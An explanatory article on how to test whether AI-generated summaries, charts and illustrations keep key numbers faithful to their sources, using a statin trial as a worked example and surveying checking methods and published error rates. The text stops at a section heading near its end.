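# Testing whether AI keeps the numbers right when it turns data into summaries, charts, illustrations and stories

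## What re-rendering data means and how it can mislead

Re-rendering data means taking recorded information, such as the result of a drug trial, a court file or a table of sales, and presenting it in another form. People have always done this by hand, and AI models now do much of it, turning reports into bullet points, tables into charts, and articles into illustrations, podcasts and short stories. The new version is usually easier to take in than the original. Readers have some reason to trust it because it comes from a real record, but it can still get the number they need wrong.

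In March 2025 the financial news service Bloomberg correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on imported cars as soon as that day, but the AI-written bullet-point summary of the article gave the wrong timing for a broader tariff action. Roush (2025), in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*, cites a New York Times count of at least three dozen AI summaries that Bloomberg had to correct that year. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards, according to The Washington Times (2025), which also found a summary that wrongly described the steelworkers' union as opposing a mill owner's plans. The count and the reply may both be right, but a trader who read only the tariff summary could not have known that the timing, the detail that mattered, was wrong.

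The source record is the data or document that someone gives a model to present, here Bloomberg's article. The rendering is what the model makes from it. The key quantity is the number or comparison in the source record on which the reader's conclusion depends. It can be as simple as a date or a count. A distortion is a change to the key quantity or to its meaning. A wrong digit is the most obvious kind, but a model can also invent a value, leave one out, rescale it (thousands become millions) or apply it to more people or a longer period than the record covers. For example, a summary of a sales report that turns quarterly growth into annual growth contains a distortion, because it gives the reader a false belief about the company. Many errors, such as misspelling the finance director's name, are not distortions in this sense.

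### Faithful, factual and persuasive

A rendering is faithful if the source record supports it, with the meaning and scope kept. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the record contains it. The two often come apart. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The text does not give the year of the election. One of the AI systems they tried supplied "2016" anyway, and so did the journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary. The year was right, so it was factual, but it was not faithful. (The same system also named the candidate as Zac Goldwin, an MP who does not exist.)

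Researchers disagree about whether to count a correct fact as an error when it is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary. This seems too lenient for testing numbers, because a tester who has only the source record cannot tell whether an addition is correct, and most of the additions that annotators found in the Maynez study were wrong.

The opposite mismatch is a statement that appears in the source but is unsound. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report put overprescription at an estimated 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases and cited an article that does not exist. According to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, the doctor named as the article's first author called the claim an overgeneralization of his research, and the updated report dropped the figures. A model that summarized the first version and repeated "25 to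 40%" would have been entirely faithful to it. Comparing a rendering with its source cannot catch this kind of error, so someone also has to check the source.

A chart or summary can also give the wrong impression when every number in it is correct. Suppose patient satisfaction at a hospital rises from 50% to 52%, and a bar chart shows the change on an axis that starts at 49%. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, although both are labelled correctly. A chart's title can mislead too. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 98 publications, cites an experiment in which more people took the main message from a chart's title than from the chart itself, even when the title was slanted. A well-drawn chart titled "Satisfaction soars" may therefore mislead readers as much as a badly drawn one.

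Persuasiveness is another separate property. A rendering is persuasive if it moves readers towards a conclusion, and both true and false renderings can do that. But the usual ways to persuade readers (a rounder number, a steeper line, a vivid case, a missing caveat) are also ways to distort the data.

A summary can be faithful to its source even when it includes a number that the source never states. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, a 2021 paper on repairing invented names and numbers in summaries, gives the example of a model that wrote of "three" fugitives. The article never used the word but did describe three fugitives, so a check that searched the source for the number would have flagged a correct statement.

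### How a number gets lost

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source record and whatever it has written so far, and picks one. Developers of the earlier summarizers trained them to make human-written summaries as probable as possible. For a record D and a summary S made up of words w₁ to wₙ, the quantity they maximized was:

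log p(S | D) = log p(w₁ | D) + log p(w₂ | w₁, D) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, D)

As Maynez and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful. The figure in a twenty-word sentence contributes one term out of twenty, with no more weight than an adjective, so a sentence with a wrong figure can still look quite probable. Developers have since added training stages that reward accurate answers. But most language models still generate the number in a summary afresh, strongly influenced by the number in the source, rather than copying it directly.

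Pasting would not prevent every error. One of the older systems could copy words from the article, and it still wrote that a UKIP leader called Nigel Goldsmith had become mayor. Goldsmith belonged to another party and hoped to win over UKIP supporters. Another system described Sadiq Khan, the Labour candidate, as a former mayor. Maynez and colleagues call an error like this intrinsic, because the model has misused material from the source. A correct 12% attached to the wrong drug would be the numerical equivalent. They call an error extrinsic if the material comes from outside the source, like "Nigel".

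Length is another problem, because a summary has to leave things out, and a denominator or margin of error takes up words without making the sentence read any better. Sometimes a summary omits even the main point. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of a 25-second animated clip in which a car hits a pedestrian, and of a near-identical version. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. The count does not show whether the systems failed to recognise the impact or recognised it and left it out.

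Models can also fill gaps in the data. If a record does not give the year of a comparison, a model trained on thousands of similar reports can supply a likely one. The 2021 paper on repairing summaries found that models with general pretraining were the most prone to inventing names and numbers that had no correct counterpart in the article, apparently because of what they had learned in pretraining. Human examples may have contributed to this, since the BBC journalists' summaries used to train these systems often contained true information that was missing from the article.

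Podcasts and stories begin as text, so all of this applies to them, and they leave the model more room to invent details. Charts are different, and how the model draws them matters a great deal.

In the first method, a language model writes a short program that draws the chart with a plotting library. The library calculates the height of each bar, so a value of 82 in the program always produces a bar 82 units high. Errors can still enter earlier, when the model types the values into the program or writes instructions for reading, filtering and averaging them. If the model mistypes a value, the library will draw the wrong value. The model may also combine small categories into "other" to save space, or fill in a missing month with an estimate. A tester can look for these errors and changes by reading the program.

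In the second method, an image model generates the picture directly as pixels from a description, which often includes the whole data table. The model doesn't have to calculate the size of a bar from a value, so the digits and bars may not agree with each other or with the table. In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked for a bubble chart of the 15 most visited websites, with google.com the largest at 82 billion monthly visits. Google's Nanobanana-Pro, the best of the ten image models they tested, drew 16 bubbles and got some of the colours wrong. A program that works through a table of 15 rows would draw 15 bubbles. Across all ten models, titles and decoration were correct more often than the data. This can mislead readers, because a polished title makes a graphic look reliable.

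The same thing happened in public in July 2026, when the US State Department showed a map of Africa with the wrong label on every country at an international AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. The map put Nigeria in the Sahara. Reuters' *US Govt Map of Africa Mislabels Every Country At Global Conference* (2026) identified a watermark in the image that indicates the use of OpenAI tools. The department said a staffer had altered the slides in a hurry. The map was in an official presentation on health agreements, and nothing about that setting would have warned viewers who did not know the geography that it was wrong.

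### What a model judge does

Checking renderings by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model judge, an AI model that decides whether a rendering agrees with its source record. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the summaries that Google places on its search pages, uses a judge with two prompts. With the first, the judge splits a summary into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. In a chart, a claim can be a single plotted value. With the second, the judge compares the claims with the text of the cited pages and gives each one of five labels: clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. The judge labelled as incorrect the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, because the cited pages describe a flyby. "Omitted" means that the point is missing from the sources. The claim that the company AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival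 got this label because no cited page mentions AXS. "Ambiguous" covers sources that contradict each other, as when one page dated a film to 2023 and another to 2024.

The judge for pictures needs to be a model that can interpret images. Tang and colleagues turned each request into yes/no questions, such as whether the title is present or whether the sizes match the data, and had the judge answer them from the graphic. Anything unclear counted as a failure.

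A judge can make mistakes. If it checks only the claims in the rendering, it also can't detect what the rendering leaves out. A summary of the crash clip that correctly described the car, the junction and the pedestrian but omitted the collision would pass on every claim. To detect the omission, the judge needs a list from the source record of what the summary should include.

### Two lines of research

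Writers on statistics were concerned about numbers that are correct but misleading long before AI. Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) introduced a broad public to biased samples, misused averages and deceptive graphs. Edward Tufte's *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983) focused on graphics and introduced the lie factor, which compares the size of an effect as drawn with its size in the data. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes later research. Pandey and colleagues ran experiments to measure how far distorted charts change what viewers perceive, and Lo and colleagues sorted misleading charts from real life into 74 kinds of visual issue. Fu and colleagues add their own taxonomy, which also covers text and reasoning.

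Most of this work is about people who have the data and make poor or dishonest choices about how to show them. Its warnings about axes and titles also apply to AI charts with little change. It is less useful for errors such as drawing a sixteenth bubble for fifteen data points, which human designers don't often make.

The other line comes from computer science and concerns factual consistency in automatic summaries. For years researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In the London example, ROUGE scored a false sentence almost as high as a nearly correct one. The sentence that made a non-existent UKIP leader mayor scored 45.7 for shared single words, and the one that said Goldsmith had been chosen to stand scored 50.0. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators examine each summary of 500 BBC articles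 and found altered or invented content in most of them. They also found that tests of entailment, meaning whether the article implies the summary, followed human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. The systems in that study are long obsolete, so its error counts are out of date, but its point about how to measure faithfulness still holds.

*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes two of the automatic checks that followed: FactCC, which classifies each sentence as entailed by the source or not, and a method by Nan and colleagues that looks up the summary's named entities in the source. According to the paper, FactCC cannot distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. The entity method would accept "former mayor Sadiq Khan" because the name is in the article, even if "former" is wrong. By 2025 researchers were using general-purpose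 models as judges, but these also had trouble with hard cases. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected summaries on which leading detectors disagreed, had human experts label them, and found that most detectors were right only about half the time. Because the cases were chosen for being difficult, this result doesn't measure everyday accuracy, but it does cover the kind of case for which people most want a judge.

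### The order of a test

The tester starts by writing down the reference, which is the key quantity from the source record with its unit, population, period, comparator and uncertainty. The tester does this before looking at any rendering, because someone who reads a fluent summary first can easily assume that whatever it left out was unimportant.

The tester then checks the output against that entry with a method that suits the form, such as reading the code behind a chart or counting the bubbles in a picture. Next, the tester gives the model the same record twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to persuade, so that any difference in distortion is due to the request. After that, the tester checks what readers take from the output, because a chart can pass every check on its values and still give people the wrong idea.

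If a model judge did any of the checking, the tester has to validate it against human judgements before relying on its results. The tester can then report the distortion rate, and should give both the share of claims that are distorted and the share of renderings with at least one distorted claim. If ten summaries contain ten claims each and every summary has one wrong figure, 10% of the claims are distorted and 100% of the summaries contain a distorted claim.

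## Writing down the key quantity before testing

A record usually contains many more numbers than its readers need, so the tester has to decide which one to check. It helps to write down the conclusion readers will draw and then ask which number, if it were different, would change that conclusion. For someone deciding whether to take a drug, that number is probably how much the drug lowers the chance of illness. For a manager reading a sales report, it may be last quarter's growth. If two numbers matter equally, the tester gives each its own entry.

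Medical researchers do something similar under CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting randomised trials. They name a primary outcome in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says this should be the outcome that matters most to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the result. Researchers also specify what they will measure and when, what form each participant's result will take, and how they will combine the results for each group. The same guide cites evidence that the outcomes in published papers often differ from those registered, frequently in ways that favour statistically significant results. A tester who chooses the key quantity after reading the rendering can similarly end up picking a number that the model happened to get right.

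A trial of pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, is a good worked example. In *Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease with Pravastatin in Men with Hypercholesterolemia*, Shepherd, Cobbe and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned 6,595 Scottish men to take the drug or a placebo and followed them for an average of 4.9 years. Their main results table covers twenty outcomes, including strokes, cancers and suicides. The primary outcome was a first coronary event, meaning a non-fatal heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. Over five years, an estimated 7.9% of the placebo group and 5.5% of the pravastatin group had one.

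### Three correct figures from one result

Mash, Fatusin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical trial methods for family medicine and primary care*, use this trial to show how differently the same result can come across. The calculations are short:

Absolute risk reduction = 7.9% − 5.5% = 2.4 percentage points

Relative risk reduction = 2.4 ÷ 7.9 = 0.304, or about 30%

Number needed to treat = 1 ÷ 0.024 = 41.7, or about 42

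The relative figure is the share of expected events that the drug prevents. The last figure means that if 42 such men take pravastatin for five years, one on average avoids an event. All three figures are correct, but "30% lower risk" makes the drug sound powerful, while "one man in 42" draws attention to the 41 who don't benefit. Mash and colleagues say that doctors and patients are much more likely to be impressed by the 30%.

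The relative figure has a legitimate use in applying a trial's result to other patients. In the pravastatin trial, the risk fell from 10.4% to 7.0% among smokers and from 6.0% to 4.3% among non-smokers. The relative reduction was 31% in both groups, but the absolute reduction was 3.4 points for smokers and 1.7 for non-smokers, or about 29 and 59 men treated per event avoided. The relative figure is therefore the better starting point for a new group of patients. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT standards, recommends giving both measures for this reason, and because a relative figure alone can overstate the effect when the outcome is rare. A drug that lowers a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 halves it, yet doctors would have to treat 10,000 people to prevent one case.

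It is safest to write down both risks, 7.9% and 5.5%, because the tester can calculate the other figures from them. The tester can't calculate the risks from a figure such as the 30% reduction, which fits both a fall from 7.9% to 5.5% and a fall from 0.79% to 0.55%.

Some records don't give both the relative and the absolute measure. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8 to 20% of trials reported both. If a record gives only a relative reduction, the tester should write "not stated" for the absolute one. Any absolute reduction in the model's output is then invented, even if the number looks plausible.

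### The reference entry

The reference entry has eight fields. For each one, the right-hand column gives a false or misleading statement that a tester could miss by leaving that field blank.

| Field | Entry for the pravastatin trial | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | First coronary event: 7.9% on placebo, 5.5% on pravastatin | "Pravastatin cut deaths by 30%" |
| Unit | Percentage of men; difference in percentage points | "The risk fell by 2.4%" |
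| Population | Men aged 45 to 64 with high cholesterol and no previous heart attack | "Adults on pravastatin have 30% fewer coronary events" |
| Period | Five years | "Treating 42 men for a year prevents one event" |
| Comparator | Placebo, with dietary advice for both groups | "30% fewer events than on older cholesterol drugs" |
| Denominator | Each group separately: 3,293 on placebo, 3,302 on pravastatin | "The drug spared only 74 of 6,595 men, or 1.1%" |
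| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction: 17 to 43% | "Pravastatin prevents at least 30% of events" |
| Permitted rounding | Relative reduction of 30 or 31%; "about 40" men treated per event avoided | "8% against 5%", which implies a 38% reduction |

The false statement about deaths is tempting because deaths from any cause did fall, from 4.1% to 3.2%, but the confidence interval for that 22% reduction includes zero at its lower end. In the statement about 74 men, the count is correct, since there were 248 events on placebo and 174 on pravastatin. But only half the men took the drug, so dividing by all of them makes the benefit look about half as large as it was.

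The test needs to allow some variation in how units are written. Mash and colleagues, like many doctors, write the absolute reduction as 2.4% rather than 2.4 percentage points. A tester can accept "an absolute reduction of 2.4%" and still reject "the risk fell by 2.4%", which a literal reader would take to mean a fall from 7.9% to 7.7%.

The entry allows both 30% and 31% because the record supports both. Dividing the five-year risks gives 30%, while Shepherd and colleagues got 31% from a statistical model that uses the time of each event. An AI model could also divide the events by the men in each group, which gives 7.5% and 5.3%, and report that doctors must treat 44 men to prevent one event. Its arithmetic would be right, but the published risks are higher because some men had less than five years of follow-up, which the researchers' method (the Kaplan-Meier estimate) allows for. The tester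 should decide in advance whether to accept 44, or the decision will depend on how convincing the rendering is.

The uncertainty field also shows that the 42 is very imprecise. If the placebo risk stays at 7.9%, a relative reduction of 17% lowers it by 1.3 percentage points, and one of 43% lowers it by 3.4. The number of men treated per event avoided could therefore be anywhere from about 30 to 75.

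### Choosing between two correct references

Even a simple count can have two correct values. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) asked AI models to describe charts for blind and low-vision readers. One chart plotted penguins' flipper length against their body mass, and two of the models reported 342 penguins. The dataset has 344, but the chart leaves out two that have no measurements. The correct count is therefore 342 if the question is about the chart and 344 if it is about the dataset.

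The tester has to choose the reference that fits the reader's question, and should write down the step that connects the two numbers, such as "342, after excluding two penguins without measurements". The same problem comes up whenever someone filters data before presenting it, for example by removing returned goods from sales or blank answers from a survey.

The penguins were part of a larger experiment with 102 charts and three models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Each model described every chart four times, once from the image and supporting material such as data tables and captions, once from the material alone, once from the image alone, and once from the image with a notice that the researchers were withholding the material. The models wrote 1,224 descriptions in total and labelled each claim as direct (supported by the input), derived from the input, or speculative.

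For the 76 charts with machine-readable data, Eliza and Rahman automatically checked the numbers in the direct claims against the data. They found matches for 3,264 of 4,210 numbers, or 77.5%. The match rate was about 80% for Gemini and GPT and 71% for Llama. Adding the supporting material to the image raised the match rate by 4.5 percentage points for GPT and 6.6 for Llama, with no clear change for Gemini.

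The other 22.5% is not an error rate, because a correct count from a filtered chart may have no match in the unfiltered table, and a number that does match may belong to the wrong category. The audit also accepted any number within 0.5 or 2% of a reference value, whichever was larger. With 344 as the reference, that allows a difference of almost 7, so 342 would pass and the audit would miss the discrepancy in the penguin case.

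The same tolerance is far too loose for small percentages. It would accept 8.4% for the placebo group and 5.0% for the pravastatin group, which together imply a 40% reduction. A tester who allows rounding should therefore set a limit for the comparison as well as for each value.

### Kinds of distortion

Once the entry is written, the tester can use it to name each error in a number. In a summary of the pravastatin trial, a model *alters* a value if it writes 6.5% instead of 5.5% or swaps the two groups. It *invents* a value if it adds a cost per patient. It *omits* one if it reports that 5.5% of treated men had an event but leaves out the placebo figure, which readers need to tell whether the drug helped. It *rescales* the five-year risk if it writes "7.9% a year", and it *overextends* the result if it applies the finding to women.

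These five kinds overlap with a more detailed scheme called TIC, a taxonomy of issues in data communication. Fu and colleagues drew its first version from 34 earlier works and revised it while annotating 700 real data narratives. These were 300 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true, 200 charts with accompanying text from research datasets, and 200 narratives from three websites that dispute the scientific consensus on climate or vaccines. The taxonomy has six parts: data, quantitative analysis, visual encoding (how a chart turns values into positions, shapes and colours), text, reasoning, and readers' interpretation.

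Altered values mostly belong to the text part, under "numeric inaccuracy", which also covers a correct number with the wrong year or population attached. Rescaling can happen in the analysis, in the wording or on the axis of a chart. Omissions fall under several parts, because a missing margin of error is a problem of analysis, an unstated population is one of wording, and a conveniently chosen period is one of reasoning. Overextension is a reasoning error. The closest match for invented values is claims with no supporting data, which Fu and colleagues put in the data part. The rest of the data part, such as biased samples, concerns flaws in the record itself, which a faithful rendering will repeat. The sixth part concerns how readers interpret what they see, so the tester has to study readers to find these errors.

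Numeric inaccuracy was the most common problem across all the narratives, at 20.2%, and it affected 35.0% of the fact-checked claims. On the three websites, the most common problem was selective reasoning, at 24.4%, and the figures themselves were often valid. A test that checks only digits would miss much of this selective reasoning. The percentages are weak evidence of how often data narratives in general go wrong, because Fu and colleagues deliberately looked for problematic ones and did not formally measure how well their annotators agreed.

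Fu and colleagues also describe scope dilution, a pattern they had not found in earlier work. It makes a problem look small by setting it against a very large background, for example by giving COVID-19 deaths as a share of the whole population. Testers tend to look for exaggeration, so it is worth recording the direction of each error.

### Hard cases

Rounding each number correctly can still distort the comparison between them. Rounded to whole numbers, 7.9% becomes 8% and 5.5% becomes 6%. The gap then shrinks from 2.4 points to 2, the relative reduction falls from 30% to 25%, and the number needed to treat rises from 42 to 50. A tester could accept this in a passing mention but should reject it where the comparison is the main point. Describing the 30% reduction as "nearly a third" is a closer call. The phrase favours the drug by suggesting a figure nearer 33%, and "about three in ten"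 is just as easy to read, so a strict entry would allow only "about three in ten".

Results for subsets are harder to judge. Pravastatin reduced coronary events by 40% among men under 55 and by 27% among older men. A summary that gives the 40% is faithful if it names the age group; otherwise it applies the result too broadly. But even a faithful summary can suggest that younger men benefit much more, which the trial does not show. The confidence intervals overlap widely (16 to 56% and 8 to 43%), and the absolute reductions were almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.5 percentage points. Shepherd and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance and concluded that age did not affect the relative reduction. The CONSORT guide warns that claims about subgroups often lack proper statistical support. It is reasonable to accept a subset result if the rendering names the subset and also gives the result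 for the whole group, which it can omit if the reader asked only about the subset.

A summary can also use correct numbers in the wrong comparison. For example, it might report that 5.5% of men on pravastatin had a coronary event, against 9.8% on placebo. A program that searches the record will find both numbers. But 9.8% is the placebo risk for men aged 55 and over, so the comparison wrongly implies a 44% reduction. Since the key quantity is the comparison, this counts as an altered value even though both numbers match the record.

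Some errors fit more than one kind. Leaving out "under 55" is an omission that also overextends the result. The tester can record both labels but should count the claim once, or the distortion rate will depend on how many labels the scheme offers.

### When an omission counts as a distortion

A summary has to leave things out. A headline has no room for all eight fields, and a tester who requires them all will fail every short rendering, including the good ones. The tester therefore needs a rule that separates harmless omissions from misleading ones.

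US securities law makes a comparable distinction. According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), an investor argued that a company had concealed how a new shipping regulation would affect one of its businesses. The Supreme Court held that an omission can violate the anti-fraud rule at issue if it makes an actual statement misleading, but that silence alone does not.

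The half-truth test is a good start for renderings. An omission counts as a distortion if restoring the missing information would substantially change the conclusion a reasonable reader draws from the rendering. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article reporting that a city's administrative spending rose by 20%. The figure is accurate, but most of the increase came from a change in how the city classified its budget. If the source record mentions the change, a summary that leaves it out is distorted.

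The legal rule is too lenient for summaries. A company need not discuss every subject, but a summary implies that it covers the main point of its source. Leaving out the key quantity should therefore count as a distortion too, just as the summaries of the crash clip failed because they never mentioned the collision.

Under this rule, a summary of the pravastatin trial can omit the 40 mg dose. It can probably omit "placebo" too, because most readers will assume a comparison with no drug. If women will use the summary to make a decision, it must say that all the participants were men. Whether it can omit the absolute risks depends on the readers. *Legacy effect of statins* (Kashef and Giugliano, 2016), written for specialists, gives the trial's population, comparator, period and outcome, but reports the result only as a 31% relative reduction. Cardiologists know roughly what the underlying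 risk is, but a patient would not. The tester should name the intended readers in advance and mark which fields they need.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar rule into a procedure for checking news previews (a headline with its image). An AI model writes down what it would conclude from the preview alone, then from the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the two conclusions differ substantially on the nature or implications of the event. Three human annotators agreed with more than 94% of the resulting labels, but cases on which the two labelling models disagreed had already been removed. A tester can use the same procedure with people by giving the rendering to one person and the source record to another.

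Smaller models did poorly when Li and colleagues asked them to find the misleading previews. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, found 42% of them, and a version almost thirty times larger found 76%. The previews were misleading more often because they left out background than because they changed the frame entirely.

The same study weakens the argument that there is not enough space. Half of its 6,000 previews were misleading, and the researchers included a misleading preview only if they could correct it with a new headline at most three words longer. The study therefore does not show how often such a small change is enough. For the pravastatin trial, adding "from 7.9% to 5.5% over five years" after the 30% figure takes seven words.

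## Checking the numbers in a written summary

Suppose a model summarizes the pravastatin trial like this:

> Within five years, 5.5% of the men on pravastatin had a first coronary event. Doctors need to treat 24 men to prevent one event. The benefit lasts for ten years after treatment ends.

Only the first of these three numbers is correct. A tester who reads the summary as a whole could easily accept all three, because they fit together and sound like trial results. Checking each claim separately reveals the two errors and an omission.

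### The procedure

The tester starts by splitting the summary into claims. Here each sentence is one claim, but a longer sentence can contain several. Each claim has to keep the details that give its number meaning. A language model can do the splitting. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had a model break long summaries into single facts and then checked a sample by hand. Between 96% and almost 100% of the facts were in the summary, depending on the length of the source. Someone should still look through the list, because the test will count any fact the splitting model made up as an error in the summary.

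Next, the tester writes down what each number measures, including its unit, population, period and comparator. Some numbers fail at this point. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of writing public-health reports from COVID-19 projections. One method produced "the model projects 1,707 deaths" without naming the scenario. The projections covered several scenarios with different vaccination policies, so there was no single value to compare the 1,707 with.

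The tester then looks for the passage or table cell behind each number, or recalculates the number, and gives the claim one of four labels:

- **Supported:** the record gives the number with the same meaning, or a calculation from the record reproduces it within the permitted rounding.
- **Altered:** the record gives a different value for the same thing, or the same value for a different thing. This includes rescaled and overextended numbers.
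- **Unsupported:** the record has nothing that could confirm the number.
- **Unclear:** the claim is too vague to compare with the record, or the record contradicts itself.

For the pravastatin summary, the result is:

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% of men on pravastatin had an event within five years | Estimated five-year risk in the pravastatin group: 5.5% | Supported |
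| Doctors need to treat 24 men to prevent one event | 1 ÷ (0.079 − 0.055) = 41.7, or about 42 | Altered |
| The benefit lasts for ten years after treatment ends | None; the average follow-up was 4.9 years | Unsupported |

Swapping the digits of 42, so that 24 men are treated per event avoided, raises the implied absolute reduction to 4.2 percentage points, about 1.7 times the real one. The ten-year claim might be true, but a trial with less than five years of follow-up can't show it. The tester should also record that both errors make the drug look better.

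Finally, the tester checks whether the summary includes the key quantity from the reference entry. This summary leaves out the placebo risk of 7.9%, and none of the labels in the table indicates the omission.

### What each method misses

The simplest automatic check is a program that searches the record for every number in the summary. It is fast and finds many typing errors. But if the record gives only the two risks, the program will reject the correct 42 as well as the incorrect 24. It will also accept a number that appears in the record but describes something else. Datta and colleagues found that LIDA, an older tool for describing datasets, could report the largest value in the whole dataset as if it were the projection for a scenario.

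An entailment model judges whether one text implies another, so it can recognise a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues used one called MiniCheck to compare each fact a with every part d of the source D, and kept the highest score:

score(a) = max M(d, a), over all d in D

M(d, a) is the model's estimate of how well d supports a. This works for a fact that comes from one passage, but less well for a comparison that draws on two. If one passage gives the placebo risk and another gives the pravastatin risk, neither supports "the risk fell by 2.4 percentage points" by itself, so a correct claim may get a low score.

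Entailment scores can also fail to pick out invented material. For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials, for doctors, patients and insurers. An entailment model scored all of them, and one person scored 51 by hand. The entailment scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the person's ratings for unsupported claims. Williams attributes this to plausible additions getting normal scores when they contradict nothing in the record. That may be part of the reason, but the average entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summaries. The entailment model gave most sentences low scores, presumably including many correct ones. A larger entailment model might do better.

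A question-answering check turns each number into a question, such as "What share of men on placebo had an event within five years?" A model answers from the summary and again from the record, and a program compares the answers. If the tester writes the questions from the reference entry, the check is good at finding omissions. For example, the summary above doesn't answer the question about men on placebo. The check misses any number that no question covers. It can also pass a summary that gives a risk without its period, because the question already includes "within five years".

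A model judge is the most flexible automatic check because it can read the whole record, do arithmetic and explain its decision, but it is also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-4o judge on eight collections of long summaries that people had already labelled. Its balanced accuracy was 64%, where guessing would give 50%, and changing the order of the source documents moved the accuracy on one collection by 7.8 points. Wan and colleagues recommend judging the summary against each document separately and keeping the best score. With this method, if two documents give different death tolls, a claim that matches either one passes. Newer judges are probably better, but they can still make mistakes with derived numbers. Datta and colleagues warn that their own model verifier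 sometimes rejected a correct percentage because it couldn't trace the calculation.

People are still the best check for the numbers that matter most, but they are slow and expensive, and a specialist may fill in a missing unit or population without noticing that the summary left it out. A reasonable approach is for a program to find every number, a model judge to propose a passage and a label for each, and a person to check every claim that involves the key quantity, plus a random sample of the rest.

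### How often summaries get numbers wrong

The most direct recent evidence is a small manual audit in *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes research reports from a database of armed conflicts and from the web. The system uses GPT-5 to explore the data and GPT-5.1 to draft and check the text. One of the researchers took 50 numerical claims at random from 18 reports and compared each with the table returned by the database query behind it. The number matched the table in 86% of cases and did not in 10%, and the researcher was unsure about the other 4%.

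Five wrong claims out of 50 is an error rate of 10%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, assuming the claims were independent. The system checks each section against its sources before publication, but that check missed these errors. The audit covered only claims backed by the database, about two thirds of all claims in the system's reports, so it gives no error rate for numbers that came from the web.

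Turning articles into data also introduces errors. Karunathilaka, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compendia*, describe a system that uses GPT-4o to collect numbers from news articles and present them as an illustrated story. Two of the researchers checked 399 facts from 36 articles and found that 97.2% of the extracted values were correct. Of the captions the system then wrote, 92.3% were correct. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers compared the captions with the extracted facts and not with the articles, so a caption that repeated a wrong extraction would have passed.

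The mistakes in Compendia are useful examples of what to look for. The system had trouble with comparisons such as "A is 30% more than B", where it had to work out one value from the other. It also sometimes merged facts that shared a year and a region, even though one applied only to men. Each number was correct on its own, so a tester should pay attention to sentences that combine several facts.

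In the medical test, Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to say when data were missing, but they still added unsupported claims. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), the summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and second lowest on the accuracy of numerical results, with 2.29. They averaged 2.73 for reporting significance and confidence intervals. These scores come from one annotator and can't be converted into an error rate.

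Williams also cites a more precise measurement by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from AI-written medical summaries. They found hallucinations, meaning material that was not faithful to the source, in 1.47% of the sentences. Of those hallucinations, 44% could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. At that rate of 1.47% per sentence, about one in four summaries of 20 sentences would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent.

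#### Comparisons with human writers

A rate is easier to judge next to the rate for people doing the same work. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material ranged from Chinese novels and popular science to European law. Three annotators rated each summary without knowing who had written it. They ranked the human summary above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. The human summaries did better on faithfulness and on how much information they included. GPT and Claude did better on coherence, which helps explain why a reader can be impressed by a less accurate summary.

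The study measures faithfulness in general and gives no separate rate for numbers, although it lists shifts in quantity among the errors that remain hard to detect reliably. It also shows that the choice of check can change which summaries score best. On the popular-science articles, human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers accepted only what was in the source, because human writers had more often added true background information. The human scores recovered when the researchers also checked claims against outside knowledge. A tester who compares a model with a human writer should therefore tell both whether they may add figures from elsewhere.

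#### Why the news study measures something broader

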